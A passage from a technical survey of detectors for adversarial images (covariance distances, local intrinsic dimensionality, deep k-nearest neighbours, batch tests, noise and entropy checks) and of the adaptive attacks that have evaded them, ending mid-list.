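*A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) revises the method in two ways. It gives each class its own covariance matrix, but estimates the matrices jointly so that each estimate still uses information from the other classes. It also replaces the ordinary estimates of centre and covariance, which a few bad training examples can ruin.

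A corrupted example in the clean data can make a suspicious image look normal. Suppose the representations are one-dimensional, with clean values of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and a corrupted example at 30. The mean is then 5 and the variance 127, so a suspicious image at 10 has a squared distance from the mean, divided by the variance, of only 0.2. Without the corrupted example, the mean is 0, the variance is 2 and the same measure is 50. The minimum covariance determinant, the estimator that Zhang and colleagues build on, selects the subset of a given size with the smallest spread. With a subset of five, it would exclude the 30. A second version drops single entries of a representation instead of whole examples.

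They apply the same score to AI-written text, hallucinations, watermarks and adversarial images. They shrink the representations with a random projection before estimating the covariances, then train a classifier on the distances of clean and adversarial samples. Their detector therefore learns from examples of what it should catch, as Lee and colleagues' does. They prove robustness to contaminated training data, which gives no protection against someone who designs a test image to lie close to a well-estimated centre.

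### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Two images can have equally dense neighbourhoods that differ in shape. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a normal and an adversarial point have the same kernel density, 0.92, and the same average distance to their neighbours. Their local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is 1.5 for the normal point and 4.4 for the adversarial one.

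LID measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. In a flat sheet of evenly spread points, doubling the radius of a circle quadruples the number of points inside. In m dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the number by 2ᵐ, so the growth rate reveals m. In high dimensions most of the neighbours lie near the outer edge, which means that their distances are nearly equal. With r₁ to r_k for the distances to the k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the estimate is

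LID(x) = −( (1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / r_k) )⁻¹

For distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the ratios to the largest are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Their logarithms are −1.386, −0.693, −0.288 and 0, which average to −0.592, so the LID is about 1.7. For distances of 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the logarithms average to −0.080, and the LID is about 12.5. Doubling all the distances changes neither result, because the ratios stay the same.

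The detector relies on the data manifold having few dimensions. An attack can change every pixel, so it can move the image off the manifold in a great many directions. The image's neighbours then come from several parts of the manifold, which raises the estimated dimension. The estimate can also be high for other reasons. For example, a point far from a single tight cluster is nearly the same distance from all its neighbours, which gives a high estimate whatever the cluster's dimension.

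Ma and colleagues computed the local intrinsic dimensionality at every layer, using the 20 or 30 nearest neighbours in a random batch of 100 clean images. They trained a logistic regression on these values to separate adversarial images from clean and noisy ones. Against the C&W attack, the AUC was 0.99 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on SVHN. On all three datasets, this was higher than the AUC of a detector that combined kernel density and dropout variance. A regression trained only on single-step attacks still reached 0.93 against C&W on CIFAR-10.

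Other groups got mixed results with LID. Lee and colleagues measured an AUC of only 0.82 against C&W on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet instead of Ma and colleagues' 12-layer network. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* found that LID outperformed density and dropout variance against most attacks. However, when the regression was trained on attacks such as PGD or C&W, LID had a high false positive rate on every dataset except MNIST.

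### Evading LID

Ma and colleagues tested an adaptive attack that added the LID to the C&W loss. The attack failed on every MNIST image and on more than 95% of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, even when the detector used only one layer. When the detector used all layers, it caught every attempt. They concluded that including the LID in the attack didn't make detection harder.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, interpreted the same result as a sign that the attack was broken. The attack could change the image by any amount, so it should have been able to reach an image that fools both the classifier and the detector, and a failure meant that the search had got stuck. They attributed the problem to changes in the nearest neighbours. The gradient shows how to change the distances to the current neighbours, but as the image changes, other images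 replace them and the gradient's direction is no longer useful.

Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made high-confidence adversarial examples for the classifier alone, changing no pixel by more than 0.015, or about 4 steps of the 256-level scale. The classifier's accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector accepted 97% of these images, compared with 98% of unmodified ones. They note that Ma and colleagues had proposed LID as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence. But the result also undermines the scientific claim, because a high LID may be a by-product of particular attacks rather than a property of adversarial examples in general.

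The detectors in that test had learned from low-confidence C&W or single-step examples, which leaves open whether better training would help. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces of Adversarial Examples*, trained a separate detector for each level of confidence, using the same attack in training and testing. These are their results for C&W on CIFAR-10, with Ma and colleagues' network:

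| Confidence parameter κ | AUC | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 89% |
| 10 | 0.94 | 65% |
| 20 | 0.83 | 43% |
| 30 | 0.83 | 43% |
| 40 | 0.83 | 40% |

Training on the attacker's κ therefore recovers part of the signal, but a defender doesn't know which κ the attacker will choose. A detector trained on all five levels caught only 42% to 45% at each of them. It lost half of its success at κ = 0 and gained almost nothing at the higher levels. One likely reason is that the layers where LID reveals an attack change with κ, and a logistic regression has only one weight per layer.

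The elastic-net attack extends C&W by also penalising the sum of the absolute pixel changes. Even at κ = 0, one version of it reduced detection on CIFAR-10 to 43%, although the detector had trained on that attack.

Lu and colleagues also tested adversarial images made on a different network. On CIFAR-10 most of these failed to fool the target, so the low detection rates there are weak evidence against the detector. On MNIST with κ = 40, C&W images cut the target's accuracy to 5%, and the detector detected 36% of them.

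### Labels of the nearest neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, use the labels of an image's neighbours and not their distances. They reason that an adversarial image starts out as a member of the right class and ends up in the wrong one, so somewhere in the network its representation must change company. A clean image should have neighbours with the same label at every layer. The method works as follows:

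1. At each layer, find the 75 training images whose representations are closest to that of the new image, and note their labels.
2. For each candidate label j, count the neighbours at all layers whose label is not j. This count is the nonconformity of j.
3. Compare it with the nonconformity of correctly labelled images in a calibration set that the network never trained on. The share of calibration images with a count at least as high is the score of j.
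4. Choose the label with the highest score. That score is the prediction's credibility, and a low value is a reason to reject the image.

With 75 neighbours at each of four layers, an image has 300 neighbours. Suppose 290 of the neighbours of a clean 7 are also 7s. The other 10 have different labels, so the nonconformity is 10. If 450 of 750 calibration images have a nonconformity of at least 10, the credibility is 450/750, or 0.6. Now suppose the network takes an adversarial image for a 1, and 10, 30, 70 and 75 of its neighbours at the four layers are labelled 1. The other 115 neighbours have different labels, so the nonconformity is 115. If only 3 calibration images have a nonconformity of at least 115, the credibility is 3/750, or 0.004.

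The procedure replaces the network's own classification and is almost as accurate on clean images (99.1% instead of 99.2% on MNIST). It corrected many of the errors caused by oblivious attackers. On MNIST, accuracy under C&W with κ = 0 rose from 0.7% to 94.4%, but under BIM it rose only from 0.7% to 16.8%. The difference fits the pattern of the earlier detectors. A low-confidence attack stops just past the network's decision boundary, which may differ from the boundary of a vote among neighbours. BIM continues well past the network's boundary. Most of the remaining errors had low credibility.

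### Attacks on the neighbour vote

A vote among neighbours gives an attacker no gradient to follow, because a tiny change to the input usually leaves the same 75 training images nearest. Papernot and McDaniel's own adaptive attack avoided this problem by imitating the representation of one image from another class at the first layer only, in the hope that the representations at later layers would also become similar.

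Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, replaced the all-or-nothing vote with a smooth one. For each of a chosen set of training images, their loss takes the image's distance from the input, subtracts a typical neighbour distance η, and applies a sigmoid. This term changes quickly when the image is close to entering or leaving the neighbourhood and hardly at all otherwise. The attack sums these terms over all layers and follows the gradient towards images of the wrong class.

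With changes limited to 0.2 per pixel on MNIST, this attack cut the accuracy of deep k-nearest neighbours from 98.8% to 17.4%. The older adaptive attack had left it at 88.9% under the same limit. When the attack used a penalty on L2 distance instead of a fixed limit, accuracy fell to zero at a mean L2 change of 2.16, close to the 2.05 that Carlini and Wagner needed on undefended networks. The comparison is rough because the networks were different, but it gives no evidence that the neighbour vote makes attacks much harder.

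Rejecting every image with a credibility below 0.1 would catch most of the adversarial images, but 28% would still pass. It would also lower accuracy on clean digits from 98.8% to 91.2%, a poor result on such an easy dataset. If the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3, 43% of its images would pass. The attack didn't optimize for high credibility, but when Sitawarin and Wagner allowed a larger L2 change of about 3.4, the mean credibility of its images rose to 0.38, compared with 0.66 for clean ones.

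Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, improved the previous year's attack by recomputing the neighbours and their distances at regular intervals as the image changed. They also started some runs from a nearby image of a wrong class, which helps when the search would otherwise get stuck. On a plain one-nearest-neighbour classifier of 3s and 5s, where the smallest possible change can be computed, the old attack needed a mean L2 change of 3.43 and the new one 2.75. The true minimum was 2.48, but finding it took 30 hours instead of 5 minutes.

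They ran the new attack on deep k-nearest neighbours and two related defences. All three could look robust under a weaker attack, but none proved more robust than a network with ordinary adversarial training. Recomputing the neighbours also addresses the fault that Athalye and colleagues found in the adaptive attack on LID. That attack might well have succeeded with the same correction, but the correction was unnecessary because high-confidence adversarial images had already passed the detector without it.

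### Local outliers and MeetSafe

A fixed density threshold flags normal inputs from sparse regions of the data. Local outlier methods compare an image's distance from its neighbours with the distances around those neighbours, so an image in a sparse region isn't suspicious if its neighbours are equally far apart. MeetSafe, a detector from 2025, applies this idea to the ten hidden units that single-step attacks disturb most. It combines the result with two older checks and flags the 10% of inputs that fit clean data worst, which is a high false positive rate for the field.

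MeetSafe's reported accuracy is 96% against classic attacks but 74% against adaptive ones. If half of the test images were adversarial, 74% would mean that it detected fewer than 60% of the attacks. In the same tests, adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, a collection of larger photographs, reduced the detection rates of Mahalanobis distance, LID, and kernel density with dropout variance to close to zero. MeetSafe was barely better than guessing on STL-10 under most attacks.

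Even the 74% may be too high, because some of the adaptive attacks evidently did a poor job of searching for adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 with a VGG-13 network, accuracy against C&W rose from 69% to 90% when the attacker knew about the detector, but a competent adaptive attack should never be easier to catch than an ordinary one. The scoring also counted an attack as detected if the classifier classified the image correctly.

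### Testing a whole batch at once

The detectors so far judge one image at a time. A weak signal that is useless for a single image may become clear in the average over many, so some methods test whether a batch of images as a whole comes from the same distribution as clean data. The usual measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a kernel k, a function that gives the similarity of two images, such as the Gaussian used for kernel density. For clean images x and x′ and images y and y′ from the batch under test,

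MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

If the average similarity is 0.5 within each group and 0.4 between the groups, MMD² is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2. If both groups come from the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the result is zero, apart from random variation. To measure that variation, the defender pools the two groups, splits them at random and recomputes the MMD many times. A batch fails the test at the 5% level if its MMD exceeds 95% of these values.

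Carlini and Wagner found that the test could not distinguish images from their own attack from clean images, even with 10,000 images. The attack's changes may be too small for the test to detect. Two CIFAR-10 photographs that differ by a quarter of the brightness range in every pixel value are about 14 apart in L2 distance, and with a bandwidth of 14 their similarity is 0.368. The attack moves an image by about 0.17, so even moving one photograph straight towards the other would raise the similarity only to 0.377. The changes point in different directions for different images, so some similarities rise, others fall, and these differences mostly cancel in the average.

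Comparing representations instead of pixels helps, because attacks change representations much more. But Zhou and colleagues found that a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test on representations still needs large batches. It detected 91% of adversarial batches of 100 images, 78% of batches of 50 and 59% of batches of 20. They argue that MMD mainly measures a shift in the average position of the representations, while attacks often change their spread.

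Their own test, USAD, therefore compares the spread directly. With a Gaussian kernel, an image's similarity to itself is 1, so the spread of a group is 1 minus the average similarity between its members. Suppose the average similarity is 0.6 among clean images, 0.4 among adversarial ones and 0.48 between the two groups. MMD² is then only 0.04, but the spreads are 0.4 and 0.6, a difference of 0.2. The measure works whether an attack scatters or bunches the representations, so the defender needn't know the direction in advance, as with output entropy. USAD also compares how the representations respond to random noise in the image, and weights the two statistics according to how strongly they are correlated.

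With a perturbation limit of 4/255, USAD detected practically all adversarial batches of only 10 images, at least 24.8% more than earlier tests. Zhou and colleagues also report that it withstood an adaptive attack. Ma and colleagues reported a similar result for LID that did not hold up, so withstanding an attack by an independent group would be more convincing.

A failed test shows only that the batch differs from the reference images. New lighting or a different camera could also cause that difference, and the defender still has to find out which images, if any, are adversarial. Zhou and colleagues mixed clean images into the batches until only 20% were adversarial, or 2 in a batch of 10. An attacker who needs only one image to get through can send it among hundreds of ordinary ones, where it hardly affects any average.

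## How outputs and representations react to small changes of the input

A detector can also alter the image and measure how the classifier's response changes. This relies on adversarial images being fragile. An attack produces the wrong label through a precise combination of pixel changes, and *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes the assumption that random noise may break that combination. The classifier should still recognise an ordinary photograph of a dog after a little noise, a crop or a covered corner. Dropout variance tests for similar fragility by randomising the model instead of the input.

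### Adding noise to the image

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, add random noise to many copies of an image and measure how the logits shift. Let y be the class the network chooses and z any other class. The gap between their logits, D_z(x) = Z_z(x) − Z_y(x), is negative because y has the highest logit. With η for the noise and E for the average over noisy copies, the score is

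S_z(x) = ( E[D_z(x + η)] − D_z(x) − μ_z ) / σ_z

μ_z and σ_z are the mean and standard deviation of the shift on clean training images of class y. The correction is necessary because noise also makes the classifier slightly less certain about clean images, and some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others. With ten classes there are 90 ordered pairs, each with its own mean, standard deviation and threshold. The detector flags the image if S_z reaches its threshold for any z.

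Suppose a classifier gives two images the same logits, 10 for "dog" and 4 for "cat", so the cat logit minus the dog logit is −6. The first image is a photograph of a dog. With noise added, its logits average 9.5 and 4.1, and the gap shifts by 0.6. The second is an adversarially altered photograph of a cat. With noise added, its logits average 8 and 6, and the gap shifts by 4. If the shift on clean dog images has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the standardized shifts are 0.2 and 7. The classifier still labels both images "dog", but the large shift towards "cat" reveals that the second was altered and suggests its true class.

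Roth and colleagues found that an adversarial image lies far closer to its original than to any other image. For PGD with a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the distance to the original was about 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other image. They also found that moving away from the adversarial image in random directions tends to raise the probability of the true class, as if the wrong label held only inside a narrow cone.

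On CIFAR-10, the test caught 99.1% of PGD images for a wide ResNet, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. For two smaller networks, it caught 95.0% and 93.8%, with false positive rates of 0.8% and 1.4%. It caught at least 99.6% for each of five ImageNet networks, where the limit was 2/255. Varying the number of PGD steps from 10 to 1,000 made almost no difference. The test did somewhat worse on the L2 version of C&W, catching 91.6% of images with a false positive rate of 4.8%.

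Roth and colleagues then tested the detector against an attacker who knows about the noise. This attacker averages the loss over 100 noisy copies of the input at every step, much as Carlini and Wagner had averaged over dropout patterns. The detection rate fell to between 71% and 81%, with false positive rates of 3% to 5%. More than a fifth of the attacks on two of the three networks evaded the detector, yet Roth and colleagues concluded that even an informed attacker could not evade it.

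### Imitating the logits of clean images

An image whose label survives noise can still have unusual logits. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, therefore designed an attack that copies the logits themselves. For each class, they average the logits of clean images that the network assigns to it, which gives a profile h. They do the same for noisy copies of these images, which gives a second profile h′. To turn a cat into a "dog", the logit mimicry attack minimises

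0.25 · ‖Z(x′) − h_dog‖ + 0.75 · ‖Z(x′ + η) − h′_dog‖

The first term makes the adversarial image look like an average dog image to the detector, and the second makes it react to noise as an average dog image would. All changes stay within 8/255.

Hosseini and colleagues also built a stronger detector, a small network that receives the logits of the image and the average logits of its noisy copies. They trained versions of it on C&W images, on mimicry images, and through 25 rounds of attack and retraining. The table gives detection rates on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false positive rate, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1.

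| Detector | C&W | C&W averaged over noisy copies | Logit mimicry | Mimicry with a term for the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise test | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% | not tested |
| Network trained on C&W images | 100% | 93.5% | 1.6% | not tested |
| Network trained on mimicry images | not tested | not tested | 62.7% | 1.7% |
| Network retrained in 25 rounds | not tested | not tested | 83.1% | 2.9% |

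Mimicry images trigger the first two detectors less often than clean images do. This makes sense, because the attack targets the class average, and many clean images are less typical than that.

Training a detector on mimicry images helps only until the attacker adds the detector's own loss to the attack objective, which cuts detection from 62.7% to 1.7%. Even a detector trained on 25 rounds of such attacks failed against a new one. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that no detector based on logits can be robust. Their evidence is narrower, since each round used only 1,000 adversarial and 1,000 clean images and they tried one small detector design. But the attacker found new images each time using only gradient descent, which can also be used against a larger detector.

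The results for the noise-averaged attack are worse for the defence than those Roth and colleagues reported. At a false positive rate of 1%, the noise test caught only 3.6% of images from this attack with the noise level in the table, but 58% when the noise was ten times as strong. A defender could combine several noise levels, but that would not have stopped the mimicry attack, which the test detected at most 2.2% of the time at any of the four levels tried.

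### Comparing an image with its augmented copies

BEYOND, which He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Be Your Own Neighborhood*, proposed, replaces noise with the flips, crops, colour changes and greyscale conversions that are common in training. It also brings in a second network, which learned without labels to give an image and its altered copies similar representations. Such training is called self-supervised. A small classification layer on top of this network supplies labels. BEYOND makes 50 copies of each image and computes two scores:

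- **Label consistency** is the number of copies to which the second network gives the label that the original classifier gave the image.
- **Representation similarity** is the number of copies whose representation is close to that of the image, measured by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

The detector rejects the image if either count is too low. For example, if the classifier labels an altered image of a cat "dog" but the second network labels only 6 of the 50 copies "dog", the label score is low enough for the detector to reject the image. He and colleagues set the thresholds using only clean images, at a false positive rate of 5%. Their printed algorithm counts the copies whose similarity is below the cutoff, which would reject the wrong images, but this is presumably a misprint.

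Against attackers who did not know about the detector, BEYOND had an AUC of about 0.99 for all five attacks on CIFAR-10 and at least 0.95 for three attacks on ImageNet. An earlier version of the paper, by He, Yang and colleagues (2022), gives detection rates at a false positive rate of 5%. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, BEYOND caught 83% of PGD images and 91% of C&W images on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it caught 90% of PGD images and 77% of C&W images, but only 61% of images from a single-step attack.

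Some of this success may have little to do with fragility. An oblivious attacker optimises the image for the classifier and not for the second network, which may label all 50 copies "cat". The label score would then detect that the attack failed to transfer. He and colleagues reject this explanation because the AUC on CIFAR-100 was still 0.91 when the attacker also targeted the second network's labels. But that attacker did not target the representation score, which could have detected the images instead.

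### Do the attacker's goals conflict?

He and colleagues argue that an attacker can't satisfy both scores with a small change. Let δ be the change to the image, W an augmentation, C the second network's label output and R its representation. For small changes,

C(W(x + δ)) − C(x) ≈ ∇C(x)Wδ,  R(W(x + δ)) − R(x) ≈ ∇R(x)Wδ

The attacker needs the first difference to be large to give the copies the wrong label. They argue that the second must be small to keep the copies' representations similar. Both outputs come from the same underlying network, so the two gradients partly cancel.

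The second equation compares the altered copies with the clean image, x. The detector does not have the clean image, so it compares the copies with the attacked image, x + δ. An attacker can therefore move the image and all its copies a long way, as long as they move together. The 50 altered copies of a real dog photograph look like dogs and have similar representations, so the two goals are compatible in principle. This example doesn't show whether an attacker can reach such a state with a small change, which is what matters in practice.

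He and colleagues' experiments suggest that it takes a moderate one. They used Orthogonal-PGD, an attack designed for detectors, which tries to fool the classifier without undoing its progress against the detector. The table gives robust accuracy, which counts the defence as successful when it either classifies an input correctly or rejects it.

| Classifier | L∞ limit | Robust accuracy at 5% false positives | Robust accuracy at 50% false positives |
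|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.01 | 88.4% | 98.8% |
| Ordinary training | 8/255 | 13.8% | 48.2% |
| Adversarial training | 0.01 | 96.3% | 99.3% |
| Adversarial training | 8/255 | 94.5% | 97.8% |

With ordinary training, BEYOND works at a perturbation size of 0.01 (about 2.5/255) but mostly fails at 8/255, where even a detector that rejected half of all clean images would miss more than half of the attacks. At 16/255, attackers could defeat either score alone but had more trouble defeating both, so the two goals conflict somewhat at that size. Above 16/255, an adaptive attack broke BEYOND completely. The adaptive attack was less effective when BEYOND used fewer than 50 copies, which He and colleagues attribute to greater variety among the copies.

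The much better results with adversarial training are doubtful. Against AutoAttack, which ignored the detector, BEYOND and four adversarially trained classifiers reached a robust accuracy of only 81% to 84%. An attacker who knows about the detector can also run AutoAttack, so robust accuracy should be no higher under the adaptive attack. The adaptive attack was therefore too weak, unless the two tests used different classifiers or counted successes differently.

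The later paper *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) ran Orthogonal-PGD against its own detector and compared the results with BEYOND's published ones, without attacking BEYOND again. The new detector did better in three of four settings, but BEYOND led by 88% to 75% at the limit of 0.01 with 5% false positives. The 13.8% therefore still comes from BEYOND's own developers, and a more determined attacker might well lower it.

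### Entropy behind a sliding mask

The sliding-mask method slides a dark square across the image, computes the output entropy at each position and averages the results. With n positions and pᵢⱼ for the probability of class j at position i, the sliding-mask confidence entropy is

SMCE(x) = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ

Entropy computed with the base-2 logarithm is in bits, and one bit is 0.69 nats. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* uses a default entropy threshold of 0.1 bits. This is strict, because with ten classes, a prediction with a confidence of 0.99 and the rest spread evenly already has an entropy of 0.11 bits.

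The score is the average entropy of the output across mask positions. It doesn't measure how much the prediction changes behind the mask, although the paper presents it that way. If the output has an entropy of 0.5 bits at every position, the score is 0.5 even if the mask has no effect. If the mask makes the network switch between "cat" and "dog" with complete confidence, the score is 0. Mutual information across mask positions would capture this switching, because it subtracts the average entropy from the predictive entropy.

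The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a 7-by-7-pixel mask. The share of clean images flagged follows from the paper's precision and detection rates, because each test used equal numbers of clean and adversarial images.

| Attack | Adversarial images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 97% | 5% |
| DeepFool | 95% | 15% |
| Fast gradient sign | 93% | 22% |
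| PGD | 75% | 23% |
| BIM | 81% | 56% |

The false positive rates are very high, and they differ because the experimenters chose the best of several thresholds for each attack. A defender who doesn't know the attack in advance can't choose a threshold this way. The method also needs an accurate classifier. With a ResNet-18 that was 81% accurate instead of 96%, detection accuracy ranged from 52% to 78% across the ten attacks, where guessing gives 50%.

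The paper compares its 76% accuracy in detecting PGD with the 47% of PGD images that adversarially trained networks resist. These numbers measure different things, since random guessing would detect PGD with 50% accuracy. None of the attackers knew about the mask, but one who did could average the loss over mask positions, as other attackers have done with noise and dropout.

### Entropy before and after reducing the bit depth

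The entropy-based detector (EBD), from 2024, measures the entropy of the image itself and doesn't need the classifier. It counts how often each pixel intensity occurs and computes the entropy of these frequencies. It then rounds the intensities to fewer levels, usually 128 instead of 256, and computes the entropy again. If the entropy drops by more than a threshold, the detector flags the image.

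On CIFAR-10, clean images had an average entropy of 7.3 bits, compared with about 10 for BIM and 11.5 for C&W. At a false positive rate of 2.5%, EBD caught more than 99% of images from five attacks on a ResNet-20. These results are less impressive than they look, because the attacked images must have contained unrounded values between the intensity levels of an ordinary image file. Such a file has 256 levels, so its entropy can't exceed 8 bits. An entropy of 11.5 bits is close to the maximum for the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, which occurs when no two are the same.

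EBD therefore mainly detects unrounded numbers. Harmless noise with unrounded values would trigger it too, and saving an adversarial image as an ordinary file would round the values and remove most of the signal. Rounding can make an attack fail if its change to the image is very small, but an attacker can compensate by making the change slightly larger.

The EBD paper also considers an attacker who uses only whole steps of the pixel scale, and reports that the detector still caught more than 90% of the images. This is hard to reconcile with the method. Going from 256 levels to 128 merges the levels in pairs, so the entropy of an ordinary image can fall by at most 1 bit. The thresholds were about 0.98 bits on CIFAR-10 and 0.999 on ImageNet, so an image could exceed them by only about 0.02 and 0.001 bits. A possible explanation is that the computer stored 4/255 + 1/255 as a slightly different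 number from 5/255, and the detector counted the two as separate intensities. The paper does not test an attack that directly penalises the drop in entropy, which it describes as likely to be difficult because rounding has no useful gradient. However, an attacker may not need a gradient, because saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file restores the whole steps and limits the drop to 1 bit.

### Is fragility a result of stopping early?

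The sliding-mask paper attributes the fragility of adversarial images to their closeness to a decision boundary. Its results fit this explanation, since DeepFool stops at the boundary and was easy to detect, while BIM continues past it and was hard to detect. A 2019 detector by Hu and colleagues, which relies partly on natural images keeping their labels when noise is added, showed a similar pattern in He and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10. Its AUC was 0.91 for C&W but only 0.59 for PGD and 0.54 for AutoAttack. But on ImageNet, its AUC was slightly higher for PGD (0.86) than for C&W (0.81).

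Attacks stopping just past the decision boundary can't explain why the noise test works. On average, Roth and colleagues' PGD images crossed the boundary 43% of the way from the original image to the final adversarial one. They ended up slightly further from the nearest boundary than clean images, with a mean L2 distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27. The nearest boundary lies in one particular direction, and random noise in 3,072 dimensions rarely points that way. An image can therefore be far from every boundary and still move towards another class when noise is added.

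The noise test may partly detect unusual logits rather than fragility. At Hosseini and colleagues' highest noise level, the standard deviation was 10, while pixel values spanned a range of only 2. After clipping, about 92% of the values end up at the minimum or maximum, and very little of the picture is left. The logits of the noisy copies can then hardly depend on the image, so the measured shift mostly reflects the logits before noise was added. The test still detected 97% of C&W images at a false positive rate of 1%. The attack used κ = 50, so the top logit probably had an unusually large lead over the others, and Ozbulak and colleagues' upper limit on the top logit might also have detected these images.

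The mimicry images are the clearest evidence that adversarial images needn't be fragile. As the noise increased, the true class became the most likely one for C&W images over part of the range, but never for mimicry images, which were nearly as stable as clean ones. An ordinary attack evaluates the loss only at the image it is building, so it doesn't optimize for the output to stay the same when that image changes slightly. Including noisy copies in the loss largely removes the fragility. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) repeats a similar criticism of the noise test, that a test built for certain adversarial examples need not work for all of them.

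Stable adversarial examples may still require larger changes to the input. BEYOND's robust accuracy fell from 88% to 14% as the limit on the change rose from 0.01 to 8/255, which suggests that an attacker needs a larger change to make the copies match the input too. Hosseini and colleagues tested mimicry only at 8/255, so it isn't known whether the smallest changes that fool a classifier can also be made stable under noise.

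## Attackers who know the detector

The mimicry attack on the noise test and Carlini and Wagner's attack on kernel density look quite different, but both solve the same problem. Let f be the classifier, y the correct label of an image x, g the detector's score and τ the threshold above which the defender rejects an input. An adaptive attacker looks for an image x′ such that

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,  f(x′) ≠ y,  g(x′) ≤ τ

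In a targeted attack, the second condition is f(x′) = t. An attack is adaptive if the attacker designs the search to meet all three conditions. An attack that runs PGD on the classifier and only then checks whether the detector flags the results is oblivious, even if the attacker knows every weight of the classifier.

The third condition makes the search harder, as Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain. Against a classifier alone, the attacker can follow the gradient of the loss and clip the pixels after each step, which keeps the image within ε. No such simple operation keeps an image on the right side of a detector's threshold. The usual way out is to minimise a weighted sum

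L(x′, t) + λ · g(x′)

where L is the classifier's loss for the target class t. The detector then often looks strong or weak depending on how well this sum works as a guide for the search.

### Why a failed attack proves little

The first difficulty is choosing the weight λ. If the gradient of the classifier's loss is 100 times as large as that of the detector's score, λ = 1 gives the detector almost no influence on the attack, and λ = 10,000 gives the classifier almost none. The gradients also change as the image changes, so a weight that works at the start of the search may be wrong at the end. Typically, the image ends up passing the detector by a wide margin while the classifier still labels it correctly. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste.

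An attack's loss can also reward the wrong thing. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) call a loss consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack, and they find that many evaluations use inconsistent losses. Even a perfect search can fail with such a loss. Their example is Roth and colleagues' noise test, which measures how much the chosen class's lead shrinks when noise is added. Suppose noise reduces the lead of "dog" over "cat" on a clean image from 6 to 5.4, a shift of 0.6. PGD averaged over noisy copies might produce an image whose wrong label has a lead that shrinks from 40 to 30. The wrong label easily survives the noise, but the detector flags the image because the shift is 10. An image with a lead of 6 would have been less likely to be flagged, but the loss rewards the attack for raising the lead further.

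Some defences give the attacker no useful gradient. k-Winners-Take-All, one of the defences Tramèr and colleagues examined, keeps only the largest activations in each layer of the classifier and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image switch units on and off, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the classifier's behaviour a short distance away. Its developers reported 13.1% accuracy under attack with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each step of the attack, and accuracy fell to 0% and 0.16%. If a single component, such as a rounding step, has no gradient, an attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients and leave the rest of the system unchanged.

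An attacker facing a randomised defence also needs to average over the defence's random choices. But randomness can help the attacker too. One randomised classifier in the same study misclassified unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could keep submitting the same image until it was misclassified. At 5% per attempt, 14 attempts give about an even chance of at least one error.

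All these failures produce the same reported detection rate as a robust detector would. Dropout variance detected 60% of the adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack and almost none from their second, although the detector hadn't changed.

### Steps that don't undo each other

The attacker's two goals, fooling the classifier and evading the detector, often conflict. Bryniarski and colleagues observed that the gradients of the classifier's loss and the detector's score tend to point in nearly opposite directions, so each step towards one goal undoes some progress towards the other. They proposed two attacks that don't need λ to weight one goal against the other.

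At each step, selective gradient descent follows the gradient of the classifier's loss if the classifier doesn't predict the target class, and the gradient of the detector's score if it does.

Orthogonal projected gradient descent makes the same choice but first removes the part of the step that would affect the other goal. With a for the gradient the attack wants to follow and b for the other one, the direction is

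a − (a·b / b·b) b

Suppose an image has only two pixels, the classifier's loss has the gradient a = (3, 1) and the detector's score has b = (−2, 2). An ordinary step of 0.1 against a lowers the loss by 1.0 but raises the detector's score by 0.4. The formula gives (2, 2), which is at right angles to b. A step of 0.1 against it lowers the loss by 0.8 and leaves the score unchanged. This holds only for small steps, since the gradients change as the image moves. If the two gradients were exactly opposite, nothing would remain of the step, but with 3,072 pixel values there is nearly always another direction. (The formula printed in the paper swaps the two gradients in the projection, which would merely rescale the step. The text describes the version given here.)

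They tested the orthogonal attack on four detectors that nobody had yet broken, and the selective attack on the first three of them:

- The honeypot defence trains the classifier to respond to hidden patterns. Ordinary attacks tend to recreate these patterns, and the detector looks for the activations they cause.
- Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network to tell clean from adversarial images by the classifier's hidden activations.
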